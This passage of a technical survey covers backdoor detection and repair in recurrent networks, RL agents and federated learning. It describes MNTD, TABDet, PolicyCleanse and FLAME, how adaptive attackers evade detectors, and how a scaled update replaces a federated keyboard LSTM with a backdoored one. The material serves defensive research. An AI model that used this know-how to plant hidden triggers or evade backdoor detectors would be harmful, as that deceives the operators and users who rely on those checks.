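A gradient can't adjust the words of a query, so for text MNTD tunes vectors in the embedding space and feeds them directly into the network. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, because a query only has to produce different outputs from clean and trojaned models, whereas a reconstructed trigger has to work in real text. The defender needs to bypass the embedding layer, which isn't possible with a service that accepts only text.

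LSTMs that learn their own word vectors pose another problem. The text models in this experiment all used the same fixed, pre-trained vectors, so each query lay near the same words in every model. If every model learns its own vectors, as the LSTMs in T-Miner's tests did, the same query lies near different words in different models. The defender could try copying the suspect model's embedding layer into all the shadow models before training them.

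### Scores by task

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five tasks, with 256 clean models for each task and 256 trojaned ones for each type of trigger. Two of the tasks used recurrent networks. An LSTM recognised ten spoken commands, and a two-layer LSTM with 100 units read a customer's electricity consumption week by week to distinguish households from businesses. A third task, on film reviews, used a convolutional network.

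The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A local trigger replaces part of the input, and a blended trigger is spread faintly over the whole input. The last two columns come from a simpler version that trains only on clean shadow models and flags any model unlike them.

| Task | Network | MNTD, local | MNTD, blended | Clean only, local | Clean only, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | LSTM | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
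| Electricity use | LSTM | 0.981 | >0.999 | 0.944 | >0.999 |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 0.892 | – | ≤0.5 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 0.998 | >0.999 | 0.616 | ≤0.5 |
| Small photographs | Convolutional | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.640 | 0.738 |

MNTD did very well on both LSTM tasks. Neural Cleanse, the trigger reconstruction method for images, also did well on the speech models, scoring 0.91 and 0.97, presumably because sound, like an image, allows small adjustments. Neural Cleanse cannot handle the electricity task because it needs at least three classes.

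MNTD did worst on text among the five tasks. Spectral signatures scored higher on it, at 0.957, but that method needs the poisoned training data, and Xu and colleagues had to adapt it to score whole models. These results don't show how MNTD would do on an LSTM that reads text.

To accept or reject a single model, the defender also needs a score threshold, and the obvious way to set it is with spare shadow models. If the suspect model's higher accuracy than the shadow models shifts its score, that threshold may be wrong even when the AUC is nearly perfect.

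### Attacks absent from the training set

The attacks tested in the table came from nearly the same distribution as the training attacks, although no exact setting occurred in both. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried attacks that jumbo learning does not generate. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each input to the next class instead of sending all inputs to one target class. MNTD scored 1.000 against this attack on the electricity LSTM and at least 0.986 on the two image tasks. The attack did not work on speech or film reviews.

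The other new attacks targeted only image models. MNTD scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on unfamiliar trigger shapes, and between 0.93 and 1.00 on two attacks that do not poison the original training data. So the evidence about unfamiliar attacks on recurrent networks comes from one attack on one two-class task.

### What the training costs

A shadow model for handwritten digits takes about 12 seconds to train, so training 4,096 of them and the meta-classifier takes nearly 14 hours on one graphics card. Neural Cleanse takes 57 seconds to inspect each of these models, so MNTD saves time only after about 860 inspections. MNTD therefore suits the operator of a model marketplace better than a company that wants to check one download. A smaller set of 128 clean and 128 trojaned models also gives good results on images, and the training would take less than an hour.

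### An attacker who has the meta-classifier

An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can add the detection score to the training loss to keep the score low while planting the backdoor. This attack always evaded MNTD and barely reduced accuracy or attack success.

The robust version of MNTD gives the meta-classifier random weights and tunes only the queries. The defender can draw new weights for each inspection and reuse the shadow models, so the only extra computation is the tuning. The attacker knows the procedure but not the random weights, and so has to develop the attack against a meta-classifier of their own. Against this adaptive attacker, the AUC on the two LSTM tasks was between 0.89 and 0.97, compared with 0.92 to above 0.99 when the attacker did not adapt. Over all nine tests, the AUC against the adaptive attacker averaged 0.89.

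Xu and colleagues write that the evasion sometimes made trojaned models easier to detect, but in their results it lowered the robust version's score in all nine tests. Some scores were higher only when compared with those of ordinary MNTD. They also describe an attacker who trains against one random meta-classifier. Training against many at once might work better.

### Reading the weights

A defender who has the model's parameters can check for a trojan without querying the model. Yang and colleagues at GE Research suggested in 2019 that a trojan might be detectable in an LSTM's parameters, and teams in the TrojAI programme used the same idea to build detectors for other networks. One pipeline that Reese and colleagues describe computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread, skewness, norms and largest singular values of its weights. It then trains a standard classifier,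 such as a random forest, on the statistics of models known to be clean or trojaned.

The order of a network's units is arbitrary, so a detector that compares weights position by position can fail on two networks that compute the same function. In an LSTM, if a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units, the weights of every gate change as

$$W \to P W, \qquad U \to P U P^\top$$

and the output stays the same once the next layer is reordered to match. An attacker could shuffle the units this way at no cost. The mean and spread of the weights don't change, and neither do the singular values, so these statistics are safe from shuffling. Another team in the programme sorted the weights before comparing them, and a third designed networks whose output does not depend on the order.

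The statistical pipeline had an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds of malware detectors, 0.95 in a language round and 0.75 in object detection. In a third malware round, its AUC was only 0.72. Its cross-entropy in that round, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every model a 50% probability of being trojaned. So a method that works well on one collection of models may not work well on another, even for the same kind of task.

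Reese and colleagues also explain why weight analysis works best on small models. A backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes in a large network, but requires larger changes to individual weights in a small one. They expect the same difficulty when a large network has an easy task, which leaves it with much spare capacity. Weight analysis should therefore work better on small LSTMs, provided that the task uses most of their capacity. An LSTM with several hundred units that only separates good reviews from bad ones may have enough spare capacity for a backdoor to be spread thinly.

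### TABDet: a million texts for each model

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the suspect model's outputs, but on ordinary text. Its detector, TABDet, takes 62,599 five-word phrases from Google Books as candidate triggers. It inserts each phrase once near the front and once near the end of each of eight clean texts, making about a million texts per suspect model, and records the log-probabilities in the model's answers.

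The list is unlikely to contain the real trigger, but part of the trigger may be enough. In the trojaned sentiment models, the full trigger reduced accuracy from 97% to 2%, and two of its words reduced it to 20%. A backdoor that responds only to the complete trigger would remove this advantage, as it does for InterRNN and STRIP-ViTA.

Averaging over all 62,599 phrases would hide the few that work. If 60 of them each lowered a log-probability by 6, the average would fall by only 0.006. TABDet therefore sorts the values, keeps those at fixed ranks, most of which are near the two extremes, and adds a histogram. This summary is the same size for every task, so one classifier can learn from models that label sentences, answer questions or recognise names. With plain averages in place of the ranks, the overall AUC was 0.59 instead of 0.94.

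Lyu and colleagues trained TABDet on 210 TrojAI models and tested it on another 210, all of them Transformers. Its AUC was 0.98 for sentence classification, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for named entity recognition. PICCOLO scored 0.87 for sentence classification and 0.72 for named entity recognition. Training on all three tasks together raised TABDet's AUC for sentence classification from 0.92 to 0.98, but the tests did not include models for a task missing from the training data.

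The method could run unchanged on an LSTM, which produces the same kind of output. Running a million short texts through so small a network would not take much computation. The defender would still need a collection of clean and trojaned LSTMs to train the classifier. Lyu and colleagues also say that TABDet cannot detect triggers that consist of a writing style.

The three approaches make different demands on the defender:

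| | MNTD | Weight statistics | TABDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect model | Output probabilities; for text, also the embedding layer | All weights | Output probabilities |
| Models for training | 4,096 in the main experiments | A labelled collection of similar models | 210 labelled models |
| Clean data | A small set, to train the shadow models | None for the inspection itself | Eight texts for each task |
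| Work for each suspect model | Ten queries | Statistics for every layer | About a million texts |

### When the suspect model is different

All of these methods assume that the training models resemble the suspect model, and researchers have studied this assumption most for architecture. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on five image architectures and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until they had tested it on all six. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 on a two-class task with only 32 test models per architecture.

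A larger test had worse results. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained MNTD on three image architectures and tested it on those and three others. The table gives the AUC of MNTD and of their own method, ArcGen, on traffic-sign classifiers with a patch as the trigger.

| Architecture of the suspect model | In the training set | MNTD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.968 | 0.994 |
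| SENet18 | Yes | 0.868 | 0.960 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.886 | 0.976 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.568 | 0.944 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.517 | 0.840 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.517 | 0.618 |

On the unfamiliar architectures, MNTD performs little better than chance. Clean models with different architectures produce different outputs for the same queries, and the meta-classifier cannot distinguish the effect of an unfamiliar architecture from that of a backdoor. ArcGen passes each model's outputs through two extra layers before classifying them. It trains these layers against a discriminator, a network that tries to identify the architecture from the layers' output, until that output reveals little about the architecture. ArcGen's performance still depends heavily on the choice of training models. Replacing the simple convolutional network with MobileNetV2 raised its score on EfficientNetB0 from 0.62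 to 0.90.

ArcGen required 1,536 training models and 48 hours on eight graphics cards. Its overall AUC was 0.69 when an attacker who knew the whole detector trained against it. Yang, Luo and colleagues count this as robust, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting a model.

These experiments used no recurrent networks, so we don't know how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves from LSTMs to GRUs. Weight statistics from the two also differ in form, because an LSTM layer has four sets of weights and a GRU layer has three. However, a defender who has downloaded a model can see its architecture and train new shadow models of the same design, which is practical for a small LSTM. The problem is therefore most serious when the model runs on a service that reveals only its outputs.

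The detector's training models also need to perform the same kind of task as the suspect model. MNTD and ArcGen both need retraining if the number of classes changes. If only the data differ, detection performance falls by varying amounts. MNTD still scored at least 0.98 on handwritten digits when its shadow models had learned from another collection of digits. When ArcGen's training models and the suspect models recognised different sets of ten objects, its overall AUC was about 0.75, and MNTD's was between 0.63 and 0.69. MNTD can fail completely when the mismatch is greater. *TrojanDec* (2025) reports that MNTD's accuracy was only 51% to 56% on trojaned image encoders, which learn to turn pictures into vectors without labels.

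The attacks used to train the meta-classifier are the hardest thing to match to real conditions, because the attacker chooses the real attack. Dai and Chen's attack, which uses whole sentences as triggers and needs only 2% of the training data to be poisoned, falls outside the range that jumbo learning covers. A defender can easily widen that range. Before relying on the meta-classifier, they can also train a few extra models with a kind of trigger left out of its training set and check whether it detects them.

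## Defending recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to collect as much reward as possible over time. Agents are harder to check than classifiers because their actions have no correct labels. A left turn, for example, may be a sensible move or the start of an attack, and often only the outcome many steps later shows which.

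Immediate rewards can be a misleading guide to whether an agent is under attack, as *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example. An agent can go right and receive a reward of 1 immediately but nothing afterwards, or go left and receive nothing now but 1 at every later step. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, going left is worth 99 and going right is worth 1. A trigger that makes the agent go right just once reduces this value from 99 to 1, but a monitor that watches immediate rewards would register an improvement.

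The trigger can also be a series of moves by the opponent in a two-player game, or a manoeuvre by a nearby car on a road, rather than a mark on an image. *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) presents an attack that uses a nearby car's manoeuvre against a driving agent with a GRU.

### PolicyCleanse: an opponent that searches for the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence against BackdooRL, an attack on agents that play two-player games. BackdooRL trains one LSTM to imitate two policies, one that plays to win and one that loses as fast as possible. The agent switches to the losing policy when its opponent performs a particular series of moves, by default 25 steps long.

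Once this happens, the agent keeps losing reward even if the opponent then stands still or moves at random, though the difference takes about 40 steps to become clear. PolicyCleanse uses this delayed collapse as its evidence. The defender has to be able to run the agent in its environment and observe the rewards, but doesn't need its weights or its training data. The search works as follows:

1. Freeze the suspect agent and train a new opponent against it.
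2. Let the opponent act for $N$ steps. At each step, its reward is the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Make the opponent stand still for another 50 steps and add up the suspect agent's losses.
4. Give the opponent a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect agent has collapsed, and a penalty of 1,000 if it has not.
5. Repeat the training with other random starting conditions, called seeds. Flag the agent if any of these searches finds a trigger.

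The opponent therefore learns to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_T^{(t)} + \gamma^N R_S^{(N)}$$

where $R_T^{(t)}$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, $R_S^{(N)}$ is the bonus or penalty, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Guo, Li and colleagues set $N$ to 10 for games between humanoid figures and 40 for a game between four-legged "ants".

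A humanoid has collapsed if it falls over. Ants rarely fall, so the defender first runs the suspect agent 500 times against an opponent that does nothing, and records its total loss $R$ over the same number of steps each time. The threshold is

$$T = \text{median}(R) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,\lvert R - \text{median}(R) \rvert$$

Suppose the agent typically earns 20 points, so the median loss is −20, and losses typically differ from the median by 2. The threshold is then about −8.1, so the search succeeds if the agent earns 8.1 points or fewer.

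The waiting period probably also helps distinguish backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. A clean agent may play badly against strange moves but can recover when they stop, whereas a trojaned LSTM continues to lose because it has stored a record of the trigger.

### Results on LSTM agents

The experiments used four simulated contests: a race between ants, a race between humanoids, a game in which one humanoid blocks the other's way to a finish line, and sumo wrestling between humanoids. In each contest, Guo, Li and colleagues tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents. PolicyCleanse classified all of them correctly within 2,500 rounds of training. It also detected variants of the attack in which the triggered agent stands still or moves at random instead of deliberately losing.

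PolicyCleanse's results are direct evidence about detecting backdoors in recurrent agents, because all the trojaned agents were two-layer LSTMs with 128 units per layer. The evidence about false alarms is more limited, because the clean agents were feed-forward networks in every game except sumo. Only sumo shows that PolicyCleanse does not flag clean LSTMs, and it was also the easiest game for the search, because the trojaned wrestlers often collapsed at any unfamiliar move.

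A single search often fails. Over 500 seeds, the success rate was at least 36.6% for humanoids but only 11.6% for ants. In another test, Guo, Li and colleagues found that three seeds were enough to detect every backdoor. That is hard to reconcile with the rate for ants, at which three independent searches would find only 31% of backdoors and a defender would need 38 searches for a 99% chance of success. The low rate may be due to the variants that stand still or move at random, which were harder to detect, but a defender doesn't know which variant they face. A search of 2,500 rounds took about six hours on one graphics card, although searches typically found something within 1,000 rounds, or about two and a half hours.

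The moves that the search finds can activate the backdoor without matching the attacker's. They were often similar to the real trigger for humanoids but clearly different for ants. Longer triggers were easier to find.

An adaptive attacker can evade PolicyCleanse's search by making the agent fail more slowly. Guo, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the losing policy and tested the result with PolicyCleanse. In each game, the attacker needed 10 to 13 attempts to produce an agent that passed. But the attack became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three of the four games, the triggered agent failed barely more often than a clean one. The researchers suggest that an LSTM has too little memory to follow a slow losing policy reliably.

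The trade-off may be milder for an attacker who doesn't need the agent to lose quickly. The grid-world agent that Yang and colleagues at GE Research built walks safely to the wrong destination and is penalised only on arrival. A search that waits 50 steps would miss the backdoor if the journey takes longer. The defender could wait longer, but that would lengthen each trial and make it harder for the opponent to learn which of its early moves had caused the failure.

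### Using the recovered trigger to retrain

PolicyCleanse also repairs the agent. It takes the games in which the search made the agent collapse, uses further play to find the action that leads to the highest future reward at each step, and replaces the agent's action with that one. The defender then trains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired with an earlier method that fine-tunes without looking for the trigger.

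In the ant race, the repair became less effective with more than 1,000 recovered triggers, while about 1,500 gave the best results in the other games. The repair took close to two hours per agent.

Ordinary fine-tuning has also proved a weak defence against later attacks. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack on an LSTM agent that plays the Atari game Surround. After further training against normal players, the trigger's success rate fell by only 5%. When the attacker used the trigger 30% of the time, the agent's performance still dropped by 81.4%. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), a million extra training steps on one control task and five million on another made the attack less successful but did not remove the backdoor. The trigger seldom appears in normal play, so the agent gets little training in how to respond to it.

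BIRD and SHINE, two other defences for agents, therefore also recover the trigger before they retrain. For a recurrent agent, retraining has to cover the steps after the trigger as well as the step when it appears. Otherwise the agent might learn to ignore the coloured patch while it is visible but still change its destination after the patch disappears.

*TMT* (2026), a defence for robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions, gets around the lack of labels by using the suspect policy as its own teacher. A frozen copy chooses each action from the clean observation. The defender carries out that action in two copies of the environment, one with the trigger and one without, so that any difference between the observations comes from the trigger. A second copy of the policy, the student, then learns to give the teacher's clean action in both cases:

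$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert \pi_\psi(o,u) - \pi(o,u) \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o},u) - \pi(o,u) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\psi$ is the student, $u$ is the instruction, and $o$ and $\tilde{o}$ are the observations without and with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second removes the response to the trigger. The defender must already be able to reproduce the trigger, so this method repairs a backdoor that another method has found.

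With a recurrent agent, $o$ and $\tilde{o}$ become identical again after a one-step trigger, and only the memory differs. The student would have to carry its own hidden and cell states through each full run. Shuffling single steps and resetting the memory each time, as is possible with a feed-forward policy, would never train the student to ignore a trigger stored in its memory.

Defenders who cannot retrain an agent can use *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which leaves the agent's weights unchanged. It treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem, simulating many possible continuations, and uses planning again to counter the backdoor while the agent is operating.

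### Filtering observations through a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues also assume that the user cannot retrain, but they alter every observation to remove the trigger before it reaches the agent, rather than looking for the trigger. If observations from a clean environment never have a component in certain directions of the observation space, the defender can delete whatever appears in those directions.

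For example, suppose an observation consists of two numbers. In a clean environment, the first varies and the second is always 0. The attacker's trigger adds 5 to the second number, turning (3, 0) into (3, 5). The filter keeps the first number, sets the second to 0, and passes (3, 0) to the agent.

Real observations have many more numbers, and the unused directions can be combinations of them, so the defender estimates them as follows:

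1. Run the suspect agent in a trusted environment and save $n$ observations.
2. Calculate their covariance matrix and its eigenvectors, which are the directions of variation in order of importance.
3. Keep the first $d$ directions. These span the safe subspace $E$.
4. During operation, project every observation onto $E$ and give the result to the agent.

If $s$ is the true observation and $f$ is a trigger that lies entirely in the deleted directions, then

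$$\text{Proj}_E(s + f) = \text{Proj}_E(s)$$

so the agent behaves as if the trigger were absent. The proof also requires that small changes in the observation change the agent's behaviour only slightly. Under these conditions, the filtered agent's expected total reward falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D} \lambda_i} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the cost of deleting legitimate information. $L$ limits how sharply the agent's behaviour can change, $D$ is the number of values in an observation, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean observations in direction $i$. If the deleted directions are never used, this term is zero. The second term, $\varepsilon$, is the error from estimating the subspace with a finite sample. The number of clean observations needed grows in proportion to

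$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}$$

The guarantee requires 10,000 times as many observations when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight. It is therefore mainly of theoretical interest for long tasks, though the filter needed far fewer observations in practice.

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent received 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger set an unused byte to 255. Two dozen clean observations were enough to restore the agent's normal score. In Breakout, the agent received the last four images (28,224 numbers), and the trigger was a small square in a corner. The filter needed tens of thousands of observations and kept about 20,000 directions. It removed useful information when it kept too few directions and let the trigger through when it kept too many.

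*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that manage mobile phone networks. It used 2,048 clean observations by default, but eight were enough to restore full performance. Eight observations can reveal at most eight directions, so these agents' inputs must vary in very few ways that matter for their decisions. The method still assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

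An attacker can easily violate that assumption. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing tile in the Breakout wall as the trigger. Tiles disappear all the time in Breakout, but the rules would not produce this gap. The filter did not remove the trigger, and the agent's score did not recover, no matter how many clean observations were used. Changing the number of directions made little difference. The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

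The grid-world agent shows how general the problem is. Whether the filter deletes the trigger depends on how the programmer encoded the agent's observation. One encoding uses nine numbers, one per square, with 0 for empty ground, 1 for a hole and 2 for the trigger patch. Holes can appear on any square, so clean play uses all nine directions and the filter deletes nothing. If the program instead reserves nine separate numbers for patches, they are always 0 in clean play, and the filter deletes the trigger completely.

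### When the trigger is already in memory

Both Atari agents that Bharti and colleagues tested were feed-forward networks, and their proof covers only policies that choose an action from the current observation. The Breakout agent has a limited form of memory because its input includes the last four images. A trigger that appears in one image can therefore influence it for at most four steps, a limit that an LSTM agent doesn't have.

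If the filter runs from the first step and removes the trigger completely, the trigger cannot affect the agent's memory. Runs with and without the trigger start with the same hidden and cell states. As long as the environments respond in the same way, the agent receives the same filtered observations in both runs, so its states match at every step.

The protection fails once part of a trigger gets through, because even if the filter cleans every later observation perfectly, the agent's decision also depends on $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, which aren't filtered. The LSTM equations show how little of the trigger the attacker needs. Suppose one cell is at 0, its input gate is fully open, and the attacker has trained a weight of 20 on the trigger. If a share $r$ of a trigger of size 1 passes the filter, the cell stores $\tanh(20r)$. The last column of the table assumes a forget gate of 0.99 and no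 further input.

| Share of the trigger that passes | Value stored at once | Value after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (filter off, or switched on too late) | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that removes 90% of the trigger is therefore almost useless in this example, because the large weight amplifies what remains and tanh keeps the stored value at nearly the same level as before. The proof uses $L$ to limit such amplification in a feed-forward policy. An equivalent guarantee for an LSTM would have to limit how strongly each action can depend on the whole history of observations.

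The filter's errors can also accumulate. If the filter deletes a little legitimate information and shifts a cell by 0.01 at every step, the accumulated shift settles at 0.1 with a forget gate of 0.9 and at 1 with a forget gate of 0.99. A feed-forward agent would be affected only by the current step's error. A filter that works well on Breakout might therefore gradually degrade a recurrent agent's performance even when nobody attacks it. The defender should test for this on long clean runs.

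If the defender later discovers a missed trigger, they have to clear the agent's memory as well as improve the filter. To avoid the drawbacks of a full reset, they could keep a log of recent observations and rerun the network on it with the improved filter. This would rebuild the memory without the trigger, provided that the log reaches back far enough and the new filter removes the trigger completely. Neither Bharti and colleagues nor Vyas and colleagues tested anything like this.

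### Detecting a trigger from an agent's activations

After defeating the filter, Vyas and colleagues looked for evidence of the trojan inside the agent, because a trigger that resembles an ordinary observation may still have an unusual effect on the network. They tested this in a grid-world where the agent must get past a river of lava. The grid also contains three separate squares of lava, and if these line up with the river to form a cross, the trojaned agent walks into the lava.

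The agent was a convolutional network. In 1,000 runs without a trigger, it succeeded about 95% of the time, as did a clean agent. Vyas and colleagues then recorded 256 neurons while either the trigger or the legitimate goal was in view. Many neurons responded differently to the two, and statistical tests confirmed that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

Their detector uses only clean runs for calibration. It records each neuron's activations over 10,000 of these runs and sets a normal range for that neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. During operation, it counts the activations outside their ranges and flags the run if the count exceeds a threshold. With the best settings, it caught 92% of runs with a trigger (a FAR of 8%) and wrongly flagged 3% of those without (the FRR). If one run in 1,000 contained the trigger, it would raise about 33 false alarms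 for each attack it caught.

The 92% is probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues compared nine pairs of percentiles with 80 thresholds each, and picked the combination that did best on triggered runs. A defender who has only clean runs can set the threshold for an FRR of 3%, but can't tell which percentiles will catch the most attacks. The detector also classifies whole runs, but to keep the agent out of the lava, it has to raise the alarm before the last step. The published figures don't show how often it would.

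Vyas and colleagues built and tested their detector, which resembles a monitor that Yang and colleagues only proposed for LSTM agents in 2019. Their results don't carry over directly to LSTMs. By design, about 4% of clean activations fall outside a range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, which is about ten of 256 neurons at each step. If an LSTM stores the attacker's goal in only a few cells, their deviations would be hard to notice among the clean ones, so a version for LSTMs should count only deviations that last. Vyas and colleagues recommend studying how activation patterns develop over time.

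Two defences from 2026 concentrate on detection during operation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) assesses each step separately, and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also works online.

Other researchers have tried to inspect agents before deployment. Vyas and colleagues describe a method from 2023 that measures how strongly each part of the observation affects an agent's estimates of its actions' value. It did well in two TrojAI rounds with lava grid-worlds. As with meta-classifiers for text and images, the defender needs a collection of clean and trojaned agents to learn from. The TrojAI challenge used 300 agents for training and testing, which Vyas and colleagues consider impractical for tasks such as autonomous driving, where training even one agent is expensive.

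### Triggers spread over time

The coloured patch and the missing tile are each visible in a single observation. A temporal trigger is an unusual sequence of observations that each look normal. Yu and Liu used a spatio-temporal trigger, which also depends on where the vehicles are relative to each other. The attacker activates it by driving near the autonomous car and performing a short sequence of manoeuvres. The backdoored driving agent lost at most 3.1% of its normal performance, and the attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time. The attacker can also set how long the malicious behaviour lasts.

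Such a trigger passes through the safe-subspace filter because the position, speed and heading of the attacker's car are ordinary. Detectors that alter or inspect one observation at a time have the same difficulty. STRIP, for instance, would have to alter the whole sequence, and changing a few steps might destroy the trigger. Evidence of the trigger builds up in the GRU's hidden state, so a monitor of internal states has a better chance of detecting it, though an attack of limited duration gives the monitor less time. Yu and Liu report that the existing defences they tried did not detect their backdoor.

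PolicyCleanse is the closest match because it already searches for sequences of actions. A defender could let it control a simulated car near the suspect agent and reward it for causing collisions. But the search improves gradually, so it works best if moves similar to the trigger already make the agent drive slightly worse. If only the complete sequence activates the backdoor, the search has no partial successes to build on. With five possible manoeuvres at each step, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps, and the right one may work only when the two cars are in a particular position.

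## Preventing backdoors in federated training, and removing them by retraining

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people type, but few users want to send their messages to a company's server. Federated learning instead sends the model to the phones. Google has used it for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri, according to *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022). Researchers who simulate the keyboard task usually train an LSTM.

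In each round, the server sends the current model $G$ to $m$ randomly chosen phones. Each phone trains the model on its own text and returns an update $u_i$, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server then adds the average update to the model:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

The text never leaves the phones, so the server can't use BKI or spectral signatures to clean it. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so it can't examine individual updates either.

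### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, simulated a phone keyboard with a two-layer LSTM trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as one phone. The server chose 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete certain sentences with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An ordinary user who types the beginning of such a sentence activates the backdoor without knowing it.

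To train the backdoor, the attacker takes ordinary text, replaces the end of each sequence with the trigger sentence, and calculates the loss only on the last word. The learning rate is a tenth of the honest users' rate, which keeps the new model $X$ close to $G$. If the attacker simply submitted $X - G$, averaging would shrink it to a hundredth, so they submit

$$u = m\,(X - G)$$

instead. Once the model has nearly converged, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the average is close to $X - G$ and the new global model is almost exactly $X$.

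A single attacker selected in a single round immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, without affecting ordinary predictions. An attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once, each at least 90% accurate. When the attacker controlled eight of about 80,000 users, the backdoor worked half the time on average over 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their own text, without scaling the update, needed far more users. The paper puts the number at 400 in one place and at 2.5% of all users, about 2,000, in another.

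Backdoors planted early in training faded quickly because the honest updates were still large. Later ones lasted longer, especially if their trigger sentences were unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that word embeddings make up 94% of the LSTM's weights and that each phone updates only the embeddings of words in its own text. Few phones have text containing the word "Astoria", so few updates alter what the attacker stored in its embedding.

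### Clipping each update

The simplest defence limits the size of every update. The server chooses a bound $S$ and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

$$u_i \to u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the server averages updates from 100 clients, honest updates have size 1, and an attacker needs to move the model by 1 to insert a backdoor. If the attacker scales its update up 100 times, it contributes 100/100 = 1 to the average, so the whole backdoor survives. If the server first clips that update to size 1, it contributes only 1/100.

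The attacker can then try to return in later rounds. If attackers add a shift of $a$ in each round and a share $f$ of the accumulated shift survives a round of honest training, the shift settles at $a/(1-f)$, the same formula as for a leaky LSTM cell. With $f = 0.95$ and each attacker adding 0.01 of the required distance per round, one attacker in every round reaches only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 of that distance, but five attackers reach all of it.

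*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated attacks and defences, measured the same contrast on image classifiers. In the single-round attack, the attackers scaled their updates. In the repeated attack, they sent unscaled updates whenever the server happened to select them during 300 rounds. The table gives attack success rates for a fixed trigger.

| Images | Attack | Plain averaging | Clipping |
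|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | Single round, scaled | 99.4% | 0% |
| Small photographs | Repeated | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Handwritten characters | Single round, scaled | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten characters | Repeated | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Clipping also protects less when the backdoor needs only a small update. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' LSTM, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a size of about 0.67 before scaling and 53.3 after scaling by 80. A clipping bound of 15, which they used in some of their tests, lets the attacker scale the update by a factor of 22. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halves the size of the update, which allows twice as much scaling.

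These figures fit another of their results, that the attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in each round. Fifty updates of size 15 pointing the same way shift the average by 50 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.75, slightly more than the 0.67 required. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that bounds on update size low enough to defeat the attack made the LSTM much worse at predicting ordinary words.

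### Adding noise

The server can also add a small amount of random noise to every weight after averaging. Enough noise destroys a backdoor by changing the weights it depends on, but it can also make ordinary predictions less accurate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack on the LSTM was still 25% accurate with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

*FLAME* (2021) measures how noise affects the accuracy of a GRU that detects intrusions in the network traffic of household devices. The backdoors involved attacks by the Mirai malware, and 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Noise of 0.01 changed neither backdoor accuracy nor ordinary accuracy. Noise of 0.08 reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to 3.5% and ordinary accuracy from 100% to 66.7%. Removing the backdoor completely required noise of 0.10, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 54.2%.

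### FLAME: excluding outliers first

FLAME reduces the noise needed by first removing the updates that would do most damage. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Measure the angle between every pair of updates. Scaling an update changes its length but not its direction, so the attacker can't hide an unusual direction this way.
2. Group the updates with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which must find a cluster containing more than half of them. Reject all updates outside that cluster.
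3. Calculate the median size of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and clip the remaining updates to it.
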